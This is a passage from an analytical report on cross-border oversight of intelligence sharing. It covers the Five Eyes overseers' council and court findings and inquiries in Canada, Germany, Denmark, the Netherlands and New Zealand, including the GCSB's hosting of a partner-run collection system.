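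In June 2026, CTIVD (2026) wrote that there was still no legal basis for joint oversight with the authorities of other countries, although the Dutch services were cooperating with foreign partners in closer and more innovative ways. CTIVD belongs to the Intelligence Oversight Working Group, a network of oversight bodies that exchange methods and discuss current problems. The group met for two days in The Hague in May 2026 and discussed topics including office automation and oversight in the "grey zone".

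### The Five Eyes overseers' council

The Five Eyes overseers have their own council, with published meeting summaries going back to 2018. Its members are expert bodies and include the inspectors-general of Australia and New Zealand, the British commissioner's office, Canada's review agency and intelligence commissioner, and the inspector general for the United States intelligence community. No parliamentary committee belongs to it, which avoids the difficulty that defeated the German inquiry.

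Under the original charter published by the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council (2024), representatives with security clearances met in person once a year and held secure calls every quarter. They could compare methods and explore cooperation on reviews where their laws permitted it. But according to the charter, the amount of information they could share might depend on agreements between the intelligence agencies, so the agencies under review could influence how much their reviewers told each other. The charter was also not legally binding, so members could not use it to demand information from one another.

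The Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council met in London from 13 to 17 October 2025. The British and Australian overseers jointly presented a case study involving what the council called "shared interests", and the members discussed the laws on sending information overseas and ways to work together more closely. The council's public summary does not identify the case. The presentation shows that two overseers can prepare an account of a common problem, but it does not show that either gave the other classified findings from inside a service.

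At the same meeting the members revised the charter, and the new version has since taken effect. They also agreed to rotate the secretariat, which the American inspector general's office had run until then. The next annual meeting is due in Wellington in December 2026, and IGIS's *Who we cooperate with* confirms that New Zealand's Inspector-General is the host.

### From comparing methods to inspecting together

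Overseers could cooperate much more closely than they do. Proposals range from discussing oversight methods to carrying out joint inspections. Closer cooperation would let overseers see more, but it would also require more legal change and give the intelligence services more reason to object.

Overseers already compare methods routinely. An inspector who has learned how to test a selector filter can teach a colleague abroad without revealing what the filter contained. Staff can also spend time in each other's offices, as when a British official worked briefly at the Canadian review agency. The services have little reason to object, because no partner material changes hands. But general advice cannot resolve a specific case. A Dutch inspector may know how to look for missing conditions on a transfer and still not know whether a partner respected the conditions on a particular transfer.

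In parallel reviews, overseers examine the same arrangement at about the same time, each looking at the service it oversees. The five European bodies did something close to this when they reviewed exchanges of data on foreign terrorist fighters. Such reviews can cover both sides of an exchange without giving any overseer new powers abroad, but the results stay in separate files.

Suppose A's service sends Lena's messages to B's service on the condition that it delete them after three months. A's overseer can confirm that the condition exists. B's overseer may find the messages still in the database a year later, but B's law sets no such deadline, and the condition may not appear in the records that overseer reviews. Each overseer could report that the exchange was lawful even though B's service had broken its promise.

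A parallel review reveals nothing to anyone new if the overseer may already read the files. In that case, a service would have a weak case for objecting that partners will be reluctant to share if they know an overseer is studying the relationship. But the partner can still keep half of the exchange out of the review if the overseer counts as a third party.

Overseers would discover the broken promise if they exchanged classified findings. The EOS Committee and the other signatories proposed a cautious start, in which overseers would first be allowed to discuss the arrangements between their services. They could then share information that the services had already shared with each other. The signatories argued that there is no reason to confine oversight to one country once the data has crossed the border.

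This would avoid telling either state a secret its service did not already know, but it would leave out some of the most useful information. In Lena's case, A's overseer needs to know that B kept the messages, which is a fact about B's conduct rather than something B's service sent to A. The material might also include a report from C, whose service never agreed to let B's overseer read it. Permission would have to cover later handling and material from third countries, which are the parts services are most likely to object to.

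National secrecy laws are the main obstacle. Officials normally may not give classified information to officials of another state without authority, which the five signatories did not have. The third-party rule would also apply again, because it is much harder to argue that a foreign overseer is part of the receiving service's own state. Germany's 2020 ruling does not solve this, because it requires open exchange only among Germany's own oversight bodies.

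In a joint inspection, the most extensive form of cooperation, inspectors from countries A and B would examine both services together. They could follow a selector from the analyst who chose it to the system that searched for it, and ask each service about the other's account while they had the evidence in front of them. But an inspector from A has no power to demand documents or testimony in B. The team would also need to agree on which country's law to apply, who could publish the conclusions and how to handle disagreements between inspectors.

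The Five Eyes council considered joint inspections in November 2024, according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *2024 Annual Meeting of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council*. Its members judged them "currently infeasible" but supported coordinated inspections whose outcomes they would share. They also planned to exchange inspection programmes each year where possible, to help them choose the same subjects. They generally preferred coordination to joint or collective action because they wanted each member to remain independent at home.

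The services' objection is strongest here because a visiting inspector could learn about informants, technical methods or other partners unrelated to the exchange under review. Limiting the inspection to one shared system would reduce this risk, although that system may hold material from many countries. Without such limits, a partner would have good reason to keep its most sensitive material out of any system that foreigners might inspect.

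Even a joint team could not read everything in a high-volume exchange. The five European overseers wrote that reviewing each transfer was becoming overwhelming. They wanted to use more automated tools and wanted services to consider overseers' needs when building new systems. Overseers might one day match machine logs from both sides of an exchange, but they would still need legal permission to do so.

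### Would partners withhold their material?

Intelligence services and governments respond to most of these proposals by warning that partners will send less material if more people can read it. The German case gives this some support, since the United States threatened consequences. But the threat concerned a parliamentary inquiry, and the court did not require the government to prove how large the loss would be. The officials who give this warning also benefit if people believe it.

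Experience with domestic overseers gives better evidence, and most of it suggests the opposite. Britain, Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden each gave an expert overseer broad access and continued to work with partners, so access need not end a relationship. It may still lead partners to share less, because they could have held back particular reports without anyone outside noticing.

Five Eyes cooperation has also survived political disputes. Vucetic and Ben Jaffel (2026), in *5 Myths About the Five Eyes*, write that the Canadian government was threatened with removal from the alliance in 2025 because it would not give in to American tariffs, but daily cooperation continued. They think trust between professionals helps limit the effect of some of these disputes. However, a tariff dispute does not put an informant at risk, so it is only a rough guide to how the agencies would react to a foreign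 inspector.

Vucetic and Ben Jaffel also reject the idea that the Five Eyes operate under strict oversight. They point to repeated controversies over mass surveillance and argue that overseers often struggle to restrain the agencies. If they are right, governments cannot assume that a partner's material gets proper scrutiny in the partner's own country, which strengthens the case for letting overseers compare findings.

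No country has tested the warning against regular exchanges of classified findings between overseers, because overseers lack the legal powers to make such exchanges. A trial with two close allies and one existing arrangement would provide better evidence than supporters or opponents of such exchanges have now. The EOS Committee and its partners asked for roughly this in 2018, within limits that national parliaments would set.

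### American overseers since 2025

The five European bodies observed that the weakest member limits how well overseers can cooperate. The United States has a particularly large effect on the system because so many services exchange intelligence with it. If US oversight deteriorates, foreign overseers cannot inspect the NSA or the CIA in its place.

President Trump fired without cause two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews how US counter-terrorism programmes affect privacy. James (2026) argues in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the courts should protect the board's independence, and notes that the case over the firings could affect other agencies. The case was still before the courts in November 2026. If the president can dismiss members at will, the remaining members have a reason to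 avoid findings that would anger the White House.

The dismissals are part of a wider erosion or dismantling of oversight systems within the executive branch, which *The Anti-Corruption Tracker* (Schulkin, Markopoulos and Nir, 2026) is documenting. Congress may also be learning less, as Banco and Landay reported.

Some of the officials who represented the United States abroad have also left office. The summary of the council's 2024 meeting lists four American participants as former inspectors general, including those for the intelligence community and the CIA. It gives no reasons for their departures, and inspectors general also leave for ordinary reasons, so the list alone is not evidence of a purge. American overseers have continued to take part in the council, and the inspector general of the Defense Intelligence Agency led a session in London in 2025.

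European services have a legal reason to follow these changes because the Strasbourg court requires states to check a recipient's safeguards before sending it bulk intercept material. However, the court did not say that the recipient must have an independent overseer.

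## Court findings and inquiries in Canada, Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands

Judges, inspectors and parliamentary inquiries in four countries have examined particular exchanges between allied services. Their findings provide evidence on the four ways sharing could let a service escape national limits: deliberate exchange, unplanned receipt, sending data to a partner with looser rules, and dividing an operation among several states. The Canadian cases are the best documented, partly because a judge who felt misled published a long account of what happened.

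### How Canada had allies intercept its citizens

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) investigates threats to the country and needs a warrant from the Federal Court for intrusive measures such as interception. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) is Canada's signals intelligence agency and works with its counterparts in the Five Eyes. The law barred CSE from directing its foreign intelligence work at Canadians anywhere or at anyone in Canada. CSE could target a Canadian only when helping another federal agency, and only within that agency's lawful powers.

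In 2007 CSIS asked the court for a warrant covering ten suspects, nine of them Canadian, in Canada and abroad. James Abbott, a senior CSE official, said in an affidavit that CSE would ask allied agencies to intercept the suspects' communications as well as intercepting them itself. Justice Edmond Blanchard refused to authorise the surveillance abroad. It would probably have broken the law of the countries where it took place, and he held that only Parliament could give the court power to approve that.

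The government's lawyers then advised CSIS that it needed no warrant to ask a foreign agency to intercept communications. CSIS did not present this theory to the court. In January 2009 it applied for a warrant against two Canadians who were about to leave the country, and Abbott testified that only Canadian government equipment inside Canada would intercept their communications. Justice Richard Mosley granted the warrant on that basis and issued full reasons on 4 May. The first request to a foreign partner followed three days later. By September, CSIS was telling its offices in a memorandum that using the allies' collection systems would be the norm.

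Mosley (2013) reconstructed this history in *Redacted Amended Further Reasons for Order* after learning of the requests more than four years later. The committee that reviewed CSIS had counted 35 warrants of the new type, plus seven supplementary ones, and reported that CSIS used Five Eyes resources in almost every case. The government conceded that none of the warrant applications had mentioned using those resources.

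The discovery began with Robert Décary, the CSE Commissioner, who independently reviewed the signals agency's work. He examined CSE's help to CSIS and asked what legal basis CSE had for involving the allies. CSE replied that such requests fell outside the Canadian warrants and that the partner's own law governed the interception. Décary accepted this and found that CSE had acted lawfully. But the allies were receiving information about Canadians and could use it for their own purposes, so he recommended that CSIS tell the court more about the help it received. Mosley read the public version of Décary's report in August 2013 and ordered the government's lawyers to appear.

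At the hearings, Abbott testified that lawyers had helped word the 2009 evidence to leave out the allies' role. Mosley found that CSIS had deliberately kept the court "in the dark" and breached its duty of candour. That duty is strict in warrant cases because the suspect is not there to challenge what the service tells the judge.

The government argued that the requests were irrelevant to the warrants, since the court had no power over CSIS's relations with foreign agencies. It also relied on a Supreme Court ruling, *Schreiber*, that Canada does not need a judge's approval before asking another state for information. Mosley answered that a judge deciding whether a warrant is necessary has to know about other ways of getting the same communications. He added that the foreign state in *Schreiber* had acted on its own territory and under its own law, whereas the Five Eyes agencies would be intercepting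 the communications of Canadians in third countries and might be breaking those countries' laws. He concluded that CSIS's general power to investigate threats did not allow it to ask allies for such interceptions.

CSIS made these requests only when it already had a warrant for the same person, which was the government's best argument. A judge had therefore examined the grounds for suspicion each time, which is more protection than Lena gets in the invented case of deliberate exchange. But the judge had approved interception under Canadian control. Once an ally knew that a particular Canadian was of interest, Canada could not stop it from detaining that person or otherwise acting on the information. The Five Eyes had agreed to treat each other's citizens as their own, but Abbott acknowledged that each agency could put its national interest first.

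CSIS officials had said it would be inappropriate to ask the United States to intercept a Canadian's communications crossing American territory. Asking allies to intercept the communications of Canadians travelling abroad is a different request, but it makes their statement less reassuring. The practice did not anger the review bodies, although the legal scholar Craig Forcese expected such requests to do so. Décary thought it lawful, and CSIS's own review committee seems to have believed that the warrants authorised it. Mosley recognised the problem because he had issued the first of the warrants and knew what they allowed.

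### What changed after the ruling

Mosley issued no formal order, but he directed in his reasons that CSIS tell the court in future applications about any request for foreign assistance and its results. Each warrant also had to state that it did not authorise a foreign service to intercept a Canadian on CSIS's behalf. CSIS suspended its requests for allied help, according to the Office of the CSE Commissioner's *Annual Report 2015–2016*.

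The government appealed and lost. In the Federal Court of Appeal's *Redacted Reasons for Judgment by the Court* (2014), three judges upheld both of Mosley's main findings and also held that CSIS needs a warrant for interception, whether it acts directly or through a foreign service. This goes further than the Strasbourg court, which in 2021 did not require independent approval before a service asks a partner for intercepted material.

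Unlike Mosley, the appeal judges did not accept that intrusive surveillance abroad always violates international law. They thought the Federal Court could already authorise it where local law allowed it, but left open whether the court could do so where local law did not.

Parliament soon settled that question with a bill that let the Federal Court issue warrants with effect outside Canada regardless of any foreign law, as Porteous, Valiquet and Béchard (2014) explain in *Bill C-44*, a briefing for members of Parliament. The bill became law on 23 April 2015, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Protection of Canada from Terrorists Act* (2015). Parliament therefore remedied the circumvention by permitting the surveillance and putting a judge in charge of it. This restored the Canadian limit but does not protect the country where the interception takes place. The Canadian Civil Liberties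 Association has criticised the power to authorise breaches of foreign law.

Allies still help to carry out CSIS warrants, and the arrangements still cause problems. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), which replaced the earlier review bodies, investigated how CSE and CSIS work together. It found that their lack of an effective framework for one collection activity had contributed to two breaches of the Federal Court's directions. The agencies accepted the finding in the government's responses, which CSE published. They were completing a formal agreement with an unnamed external partner on how the partner would execute warrant powers, and promised to show it to the court before using it.

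CSIS also agreed to take part "whenever possible" in substantive communications with any partner executing its warrants. But CSE arranges the help of foreign signals agencies, and CSIS sometimes cannot speak to them directly. CSIS, which answers to the judge, may therefore learn of a problem only when CSE passes it on. This arrangement is much better than the one in 2009, when the judge did not know that the partners were involved, but the court is still several steps removed from the people doing the intercepting.

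### Reports on Canadians that allies choose to send

CSIS sometimes receives intelligence about Canadians without requesting it. A Five Eyes agency may watch a Canadian abroad, such as someone who has joined the Islamic State, if it decides its own security requires this, and then report what it learns to Canada. The CSE Commissioner's 2015–16 report describes how these reports reach CSIS. Before February 2015, they arrived through a manual process that did not involve CSE. CSIS wanted faster delivery because the number of foreign fighters was growing, so CSE began sending the reports through its established channels.

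CSE could not lawfully ask a partner to target a Canadian, and under its foreign intelligence mandate it was not supposed to knowingly receive a report from surveillance directed at one. But when assisting CSIS, it could handle anything CSIS was entitled to receive. The commissioner, by then Jean-Pierre Plouffe, reviewed every report that passed through the new channel in its first three months or so. All of them concerned threats to Canada's security, and Plouffe found the arrangement lawful. CSE had given the partners guidance, but they decided which information about Canadians was relevant to a threat.

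This officially confirms that a service regularly receives intelligence from surveillance of its own citizens. Canada built a channel for such reports and gave its partners guidance, although the partners decided what to send. That makes the arrangement less accidental than Lena's case, where an analyst in another country happens to notice her messages. The channel opened while CSIS was adjusting to a ruling that limited what it could request. The rise of the Islamic State is enough to explain the timing, though it invites suspicion, and no official body has found that CSIS used volunteered reports to replace the requests.

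After the reports arrived, CSIS sometimes passed them back in full to CSE, which used them for its own foreign intelligence work. NSIRA found that this broke Canadian law, which bans directing such work at Canadians. CSE disagreed with the recommendation that it stop using complete reports, but in early 2024 it introduced a process that requires whoever discloses a report to specify the foreign intelligence in it. A summary of NSIRA's report appeared in November 2024, and CTV News covered the release of the full report in January 2026.

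CSE took an even broader view of messages that partners supplied as signals intelligence. The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA), which sued the agency over its surveillance, released more than 4,900 pages of internal files from the case. According to the association, CSE told the commissioner that it needed no ministerial authorisation to use Canadians' private communications if another country had provided them, and could not say how often this happened.

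In this case, an agency stated as its legal position what critics had long suspected, that national limits stop applying when a partner does the collecting. The British rules apply the same handling safeguards to foreign intercepts as to domestic ones. Canada later improved at least its records. The Office of the CSE Commissioner's *Update on CSE Efforts to Address Previous Recommendations* records that CSE's report to its minister for 2013–14 included statistics on communications acquired from its Five Eyes partners.

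### Canadian metadata sent without the required protection

The second Canadian case concerned data that CSE shared with foreign partners. CSE collects metadata, the information that identifies and routes a communication, such as phone numbers, email addresses and internet addresses. It is not allowed to direct this collection at Canadians, but it inevitably collects some of their metadata. A 2011 directive from the defence minister therefore required CSE to "minimise" the data before sharing it, by making any information that could identify a Canadian unreadable to the partner.

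For about five years, CSE failed to adequately protect Canadians' information in the metadata it shared with allies. From 2009, according to the BCCLA's account of the files, it ran an automated system that let the other Five Eyes agencies search its internet metadata. The system did not properly block searches relating to Canadians, and it returned internet addresses that counted as identifying information. CSE also shared telephone metadata without adequately disguising the Canadian numbers. CSE stopped both kinds of sharing in spring 2014.

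CSE discovered the fault itself, early in a broad review of metadata by the commissioner's office, and told the commissioner and the minister. The Office of the CSE Commissioner's *Highlights of Reviews and Reports Submitted to the Minister in 2014–2015* attributes the failure to a decentralised minimisation system that lacked proper control and to inadequate records of CSE's decisions. Plouffe found that the sharing had broken the minister's directive but did not think the breach was intentional.

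The public learned of the suspension when Parliament received that report in January 2016. By then Plouffe had also completed a legal assessment. The Office of the CSE Commissioner's *Commissioner Plouffe's report is tabled in Parliament* (2016) reported that CSE had violated the National Defence Act and therefore the Privacy Act, and that it had not acted with due diligence. Plouffe was the first commissioner to formally notify the minister and the attorney general that CSE had broken the law.

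The defence minister, Harjit Sajjan, called the errors unintentional and said the data had not allowed anyone to identify individual Canadians, according to The Intercept's *Canada Cuts Off Some Intelligence Sharing With U.S.* He promised that sharing would not resume until proper protections were in place. His claim about identification is hard to accept as it stands, because an intelligence agency can often link a phone number or internet address to a name, which is why CSE was supposed to disguise such details. CSE could not tell the commissioner how many Canadians the failure had affected.

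The Five Eyes agencies promise not to target each other's citizens, and this was supposed to provide a second line of protection. Plouffe went to Washington in January 2015 to seek further assurances from the NSA's inspector general and was satisfied with them. But the files released by the BCCLA indicate that the partners did not ask each other for evidence that they were keeping their promises. CSE asked its partners to report monthly on how they protected Canadians' privacy, but it would not penalise a partner that failed to comply, because that would damage CSE. When the commissioner proposed that partners also count the private communications of Canadians they recognised, CSE objected that this would make CSE too onerous to work with.

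CSE was unwilling to protect Canadian citizens by withholding cooperation, the sanction on which Deeks's argument about peer constraint depends. This does not refute the argument, because a service has little bargaining power when it needs its partner more than its partner needs it, as is usually the case for Canada. CSE's unwillingness still shows that an assurance may be worth little between unequal partners who exchange data constantly.

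CSE's sharing of this metadata was still suspended when the commissioner reported in 2016. Lux Ex Umbra's *Exploring the wreck of the OCSEC-2017* (2018), a post on a blog about Canadian signals intelligence, cites an August 2017 news article whose headline reported that Canada still had no new rules for sharing with its allies. In the next review year, the commissioner recommended that CSE properly assess its legal authority and privacy safeguards before starting any new sharing with partners, according to the Office of the CSE Commissioner's *2017-2018 Report on reviewing the Communications Security Establishment tabled in Parliament*.

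CSE's *Sharing metadata with the Five Eyes cryptologic community*, an undated summary that cites the agency's 2019 statute, describes a new framework. Partners get access to metadata through predefined queries, which CSE checks against its legal and policy requirements. CSE rates the privacy risk as low to moderate. Checking queries before they run addresses the fault in the old system, which let through searches relating to Canadians. But the check depends on CSE recognising which search terms belong to Canadians, and an internet address or a foreign email account may not reveal that.

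### Germany and the NSA's selectors

The BND ran the NSA's selectors on its own collection systems at Bad Aibling. The German constitution protects the communications of Germans, and a 2002 agreement between the two governments also restricted surveillance of other European targets. The BND's filter was supposed to enforce these limits. It could recognise a German country code or a web address ending in ".de", but it could not identify a German or French minister using an American email service unless the BND had already listed the address.

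The numbers became public through the Bundestag's committee of inquiry, which Snowden's leaks had prompted. German press accounts of the evidence put the NSA's selectors at about 690,000 phone numbers and 7.8 million internet identifiers over the years. Kurt Graulich, a former judge who reviewed the rejected selectors for the committee, counted 39,082. That is less than half of one per cent of the total, though the two figures come from different counts and one person can account for several selectors. Many of the rejected selectors belonged to European governments. Graulich concluded that the NSA had broken its agreement with Germany.

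The BND had used some of the rejected selectors before anyone noticed the problem. Its staff had found suspicious entries as early as 2005. In August 2013, after the leaks, an employee searched the lists and found many aimed at European governments. The staff involved did not tell the officials responsible for the service. The Chancellery, which supervises the BND, learned about the findings only in March 2015, when the BND was preparing its answer to a request from the committee.

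Germany's data protection commissioner also inspected the site and recorded 18 serious legal violations. The news outlet Netzpolitik obtained the confidential assessment and published it in 2016.

The BND responded in May 2015 by demanding a reason for each internet selector. Much of the cooperation stopped because the NSA did not supply the reasons, although newspapers reported that it resumed early the next year. A law passed in 2016 restricted surveillance of EU institutions and set conditions for joint work with foreign services. The Constitutional Court found that law inadequate in 2020, and a new oversight body with judicial powers began work in 2022.

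The Bad Aibling case is good evidence that responsibility was divided. American officials chose the targets, German officials ran the searches, and for years neither side's controls caught selectors that violated their agreement. The case is weaker evidence that either service escaped its own country's law. American law did not forbid the NSA to spy on European governments, so Bad Aibling gave the NSA access to communications rather than a way around a warrant. The inquiry also revealed that the BND had been using its own selectors against allied governments, which suggests that it was not simply a victim of the NSA.

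### Denmark's contradictory findings

Denmark's foreign intelligence service, the FE, works with the NSA to tap fibre-optic cables that cross the country. Danish law restricts what the FE may collect about people in Denmark. In November 2019 one or more whistleblowers gave material about the FE to the Danish Intelligence Oversight Board, the independent body that checks how the FE handles personal data.

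In August 2020 the board said in a short, unusually harsh statement that the FE had withheld important information from it and given it incorrect information over several years. It also said that central parts of the service's collection system carried a risk of unlawful surveillance of Danish citizens. The government suspended the head of the FE, Lars Findsen, and other officials, and later set up a commission of judges to investigate.

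In May 2021, while the commission was working, the Danish broadcaster DR and several European partners reported that the NSA had used the Danish cables to spy on Angela Merkel and other politicians and officials in Germany, France, Sweden and Norway. Their sources had knowledge of a secret internal FE investigation, completed in 2015, into the selectors the NSA used between 2012 and 2014. The Danish defence minister did not confirm the story but said that systematic eavesdropping on close allies was unacceptable.

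The commission reported in December 2021 that it had found no basis for criticising the FE or its employees. Its report is secret, and it published only brief conclusions. These contradicted the oversight board's main charges, including that the FE had withheld information from the board, but did not settle whether the NSA had used the cables against Denmark's neighbours.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the commission or the specialised overseer was right. The commission had strong powers and had heard from the accused officials, so its conclusion deserves weight. But its report clearing the service is classified and cannot reassure the public much, particularly when the overseer had read the files and reached the opposite view. The reported spying on neighbours would have worked the same way as at Bad Aibling, with the host providing the cable and the partner choosing the targets. The claim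 comes from a well-sourced press report, not an official finding.

### The Dutch overseer's reviews

The CTIVD, the Dutch intelligence review committee, chose to examine the exchanges as part of its ordinary work. Nobody had leaked the cases, and no minister lost a job over them.

The Dutch oversight committee's 2018 review of the Counter-Terrorism Group's shared database on alleged jihadists found that all members are jointly responsible for the data. This matters most to a person wrongly listed. If one service enters a name by mistake, every member may act on it, and the Dutch service cannot defend itself by saying that a foreign service made the entry. The committee still had no power to examine how the foreign service had obtained the information.

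The same review found that the AIVD had exchanged unevaluated data without authorisation. A new intelligence law, which took effect in May 2018, explicitly required a minister's authorisation for such exchanges. In 2019 the CTIVD found further failures, above all that the two services routinely omitted the third-party rule when they shared raw data. This meant they had not asked partners to promise not to forward it.

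These findings show that services sent data without the protections their own rules required. They do not establish what happened to the data afterwards or whether anyone was harmed. An overseer can find a missing signature or condition in its own country's files, but any record of the consequences would be in the receiving country's files.

An earlier Dutch case shows the risk of relying on leaks instead, because even a genuine document can be misread. In 2013, press reports based on Snowden's documents suggested that the NSA had collected 1.8 million records of Dutch telephone calls, and the interior minister at first blamed the Americans. In February 2014, the government admitted that the Dutch services had collected the records themselves, in operations abroad, and given them to the NSA.

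### Which mechanisms the cases prove

| Case | What official bodies established | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Canadians intercepted by allies | CSIS asked allies to intercept citizens and concealed this from the court | An overseer's report, which a judge read |
| Allied reports on Canadians | Canada regularly received them, lawfully, but CSE later misused some | Overseers' reviews |
| Canadian metadata | CSE shared it for years without the required protection | CSE found the fault during an overseer's review and reported it |
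| Bad Aibling | The BND ran NSA selectors that broke the agreement between the two states | Leaks, then an internal search and a parliamentary inquiry |
| Danish cables | Disputed between the oversight board and the commission | Whistleblowers, then the press |
| Dutch shared database, 2018 | Joint responsibility with limited common safeguards, and raw data exchanged without authorisation | An overseer's review |
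| Dutch raw data, 2019 | Services failed to restrict onward transfer | An overseer's review |

Deliberate circumvention is proven in one case. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service asked its allies for interception that a Canadian judge had declined to authorise, and hid the requests from the judges who issued its later warrants. None of the four countries' inquiries has confirmed the most famous accusation, that two services watch each other's citizens and trade the results.

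Official bodies in both Canada and the Netherlands found that services had sent data to partners without adequate protection, making this the best-supported claim. Neither country's overseer concluded that the service was trying to evade the law. Carelessness and poor record-keeping were enough to cause the failures. Canada is also proven to have received intelligence on its own citizens, but its overseers considered the receipt itself lawful. The Bad Aibling case in Germany proves that dividing the work can defeat both partners' controls, but the similar claim about Denmark rests on journalism. There is another official finding from New Zealand, on a system that a partner ran from a host's premises.

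Overseers uncovered four of the seven cases in their own reviews. In the fifth, a service reported its own mistake while an overseer was examining the same activity. The German and Danish cases began with leaks or whistleblowers, and they also involved the most sensitive arrangement, in which an ally chose targets for collection on another country's soil. Overseers found more than their critics might expect, but seven public cases are not a fair sample, because nobody can count the cases that overseers missed.

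## The partner-run system in New Zealand, 2012 to 2020

New Zealand's signals agency, the GCSB, let an allied agency run a system inside a GCSB facility. The ally could give the system tasks without approval from anyone in New Zealand. At Bad Aibling, the NSA's selectors had at least passed through a German filter before the BND used them.

Brendan Horsley, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, investigated after the GCSB reported the matter. The public version of his findings, *Inquiry into GCSB’s hosting of a foreign capability* (Horsley, 2024), leaves out the system's name, its location and the partner's identity. It still describes the system's daily operation in unusual detail, because Horsley could read the emails of the staff who looked after it.

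### What the system did

The partner supplied the hardware and controlled it from overseas. The GCSB hosted the system and fed it signals that the GCSB had already collected under its own legal authority. Settings determined which of those signals the system could acquire. When tasked, the system selected certain signals and sent them to the partner, which combined them with other information to produce intelligence that could help find remote targets. Under the agreement, the system could collect only metadata, not the contents of messages.

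The New Zealand installation was part of a wider programme, and at least one other allied agency also hosted the system. In some parts of the world, the system's data supported military operations. GCSB staff knew this before they agreed to host the system. According to Horsley, they had gathered information that military support was a prime use of the data, particularly when a partner tasked the system at short notice for a specific purpose.

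The journalist Nicky Hager believes the system was the NSA-owned APPARITION, which was installed at the GCSB's Waihopai base at the same time. He says it fits all the details in the public report, but no official has confirmed his inference.

### Why no minister knew

The GCSB became a candidate to host the system in 2009. The then director-general, Sir Bruce Ferguson, reportedly had "no problem" with the idea, and other senior officials saw it as an operational matter. One senior staff member saw legal and policy problems. A presentation prepared for a meeting on the subject also covered moral questions and the GCSB's need for a procedure to vet the tasking. Staff then questioned the agency that ran the system and another that hosted it. Horsley thought this investigation was reasonably robust.

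Late in 2010 a senior officer agreed in principle to host the system, and staff spent much of the next year on a memorandum of understanding. They did not take up an offer to remove the system's capacity for military targeting, and there is no record of whether anybody seriously considered it. The staff member who had worried about military use eventually told colleagues that the draft dealt with those concerns, but nobody recorded how it did so.

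Simon Murdoch, the acting director-general of the GCSB, wrote in an email in late 2011 that the agency's lawyers would have to be closely involved. He expected that the minister would at least need to know about the system, and that the agency might have to consult the Inspector-General. Murdoch left the week before Christmas. Ian Fletcher took over on 3 February 2012, and a deputy director signed the memorandum in March. The inquiry found no record that anyone had followed up on Murdoch's email, and Fletcher does not recall hearing about the system.

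The task of briefing the minister was probably overlooked when the leadership changed. Horsley noted the timing and warned that such transitions remain a weak point for any agency. Nothing in this history shows that anyone decided to deceive the minister, whereas in the Canadian case CSIS deliberately withheld information from a judge.

Senior managers and lawyers then lost track of the system. They rediscovered it in 2020 through an internal audit, after concerns about another partner system that the GCSB hosted. An equipment failure stopped the system that year, and GCSB leaders ordered staff not to restart it. They told the Inspector-General and, according to the NZ Herald, Andrew Little, the minister at the time. The GCSB later returned the hardware to the partner.

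### The agreement and the practice

The memorandum opened with the principle that foreign governments could operate from New Zealand only "with the full knowledge and concurrence of the New Zealand Government". The table compares the memorandum's main safeguards with what the inquiry found.

| Safeguard in the agreement | What happened |
|---|---|
| Partners would notify the GCSB of tasking by email, and tasking would go ahead unless the GCSB objected. | Some tasking apparently took place without the GCSB's knowledge. No record shows that it ever questioned the purpose of a request. |
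| The GCSB could check every collection request and reject any that it could not confirm was compliant. | Only one request came with any information about its purpose. |
| The GCSB could see the results of any tasking at any time. | The GCSB did not use the overseas systems that gave access to results. It is unclear whether it ever had working access. |
| The system would not target New Zealand citizens or permanent residents. | No record shows that the GCSB checked whether the analysis included New Zealanders' data. |
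| Data from the GCSB would be deleted within a year. | No record shows that the GCSB checked. |
| GCSB staff would receive training and instructions for recognising collection and tasking. | The only training apparently came from the partner. The GCSB's own guidance covered technical operation and security. |
| Both sides would review the agreement within two years, and then every three years. | Neither side ever did. |

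Most of these safeguards would have been useful if the GCSB had made particular people responsible for carrying them out. The other host agency had done this in detailed procedures that set out who reviewed, approved and carried out tasking. GCSB officials had recognised that they would need something similar, but the inquiry found no policy or procedure for operating the system.

The people who handled the requests therefore had to guess. Some had to ask the partner for explanations, and even for a copy of the agreement their own agency had signed. Their emails suggest they thought they were supposed to comply without asking questions. One wrote that a colleague had set up a separate data flow for the system, "so the process should be totally invisible to us".

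### Consent by silence

Under the agreement, the partner was to send an email about each tasking, and the work went ahead with the GCSB's consent unless somebody in New Zealand objected. The GCSB could formally veto any use of the system, but in practice this gave it very little control.

A request that needs a positive answer can't proceed until somebody reads it and decides, but if silence counts as consent, it proceeds even if nobody reads it. The record is also poor. Suppose the partner tasks the system three times in a week. An officer reads the first email and is satisfied, nobody opens the second, and the partner forgets to send the third. The GCSB never replies, so all three taskings proceed. An inspector who looks at the files years later will find no decision on any of them.

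To object, an officer also had to know what the tasking was for and that objecting was allowed. The requests hardly ever gave a purpose, and the staff had no instructions.

Some tasking may have required no contact with the GCSB's technicians either. The partner needed them to change the feeds, but if the existing feeds contained what it needed, it could use them without the technicians. The GCSB told the inquiry that it would then know only that the partner could be using the data, not that it was, but it thought this situation unlikely. Horsley thought it possible that tasking without any change of settings had been regular, but could draw no firm conclusion.

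Consent by silence can be reasonable when a request is urgent, such as one to find someone who is moving, which may not be able to wait until an office on the other side of the world opens. But the GCSB could still have required a stated purpose with every request and reviewed the requests afterwards, and it did neither. For most of the time it operated, the system could run without anyone in New Zealand making a judgement, so the case is also relevant to exchanges between automated systems.

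### At least 45 taskings

In February 2020 the GCSB reported internally that the system had been "rarely tasked", eight times in two years. It had obtained that figure from the partner, which could not supply anything from before 2018 because of what the GCSB called a system upgrade.

The inquiry found considerably more in the GCSB's own records. Emails from 2014 to 2020 contained 29 other requests to change the system's settings, each of which probably indicated a tasking. Monthly reports from 2013 and 2014 mentioned 22 instances, not all of which had a matching request. These counts overlap, so they cannot be added together. Horsley put the total at 45 or more.

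That count is a minimum, because some monthly reports were missing and one change of settings could have served several taskings. GCSB staff had also exchanged emails about large volumes of data leaving the system when there was no notification or request on file. They noticed only because the surges were causing technical problems, so nobody can say how many other taskings went unnoticed.

Although a foreign partner ran the system, the GCSB itself made seven of the eight requests in the last two years, according to the partner's records. The inquiry found no sign that the GCSB ever looked at the results, and the public report doesn't explain why it would task the system without doing so. Horsley found some of the GCSB's explanations of the tasking hard to reconcile with its records.

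### Why hosting was lawful but improper

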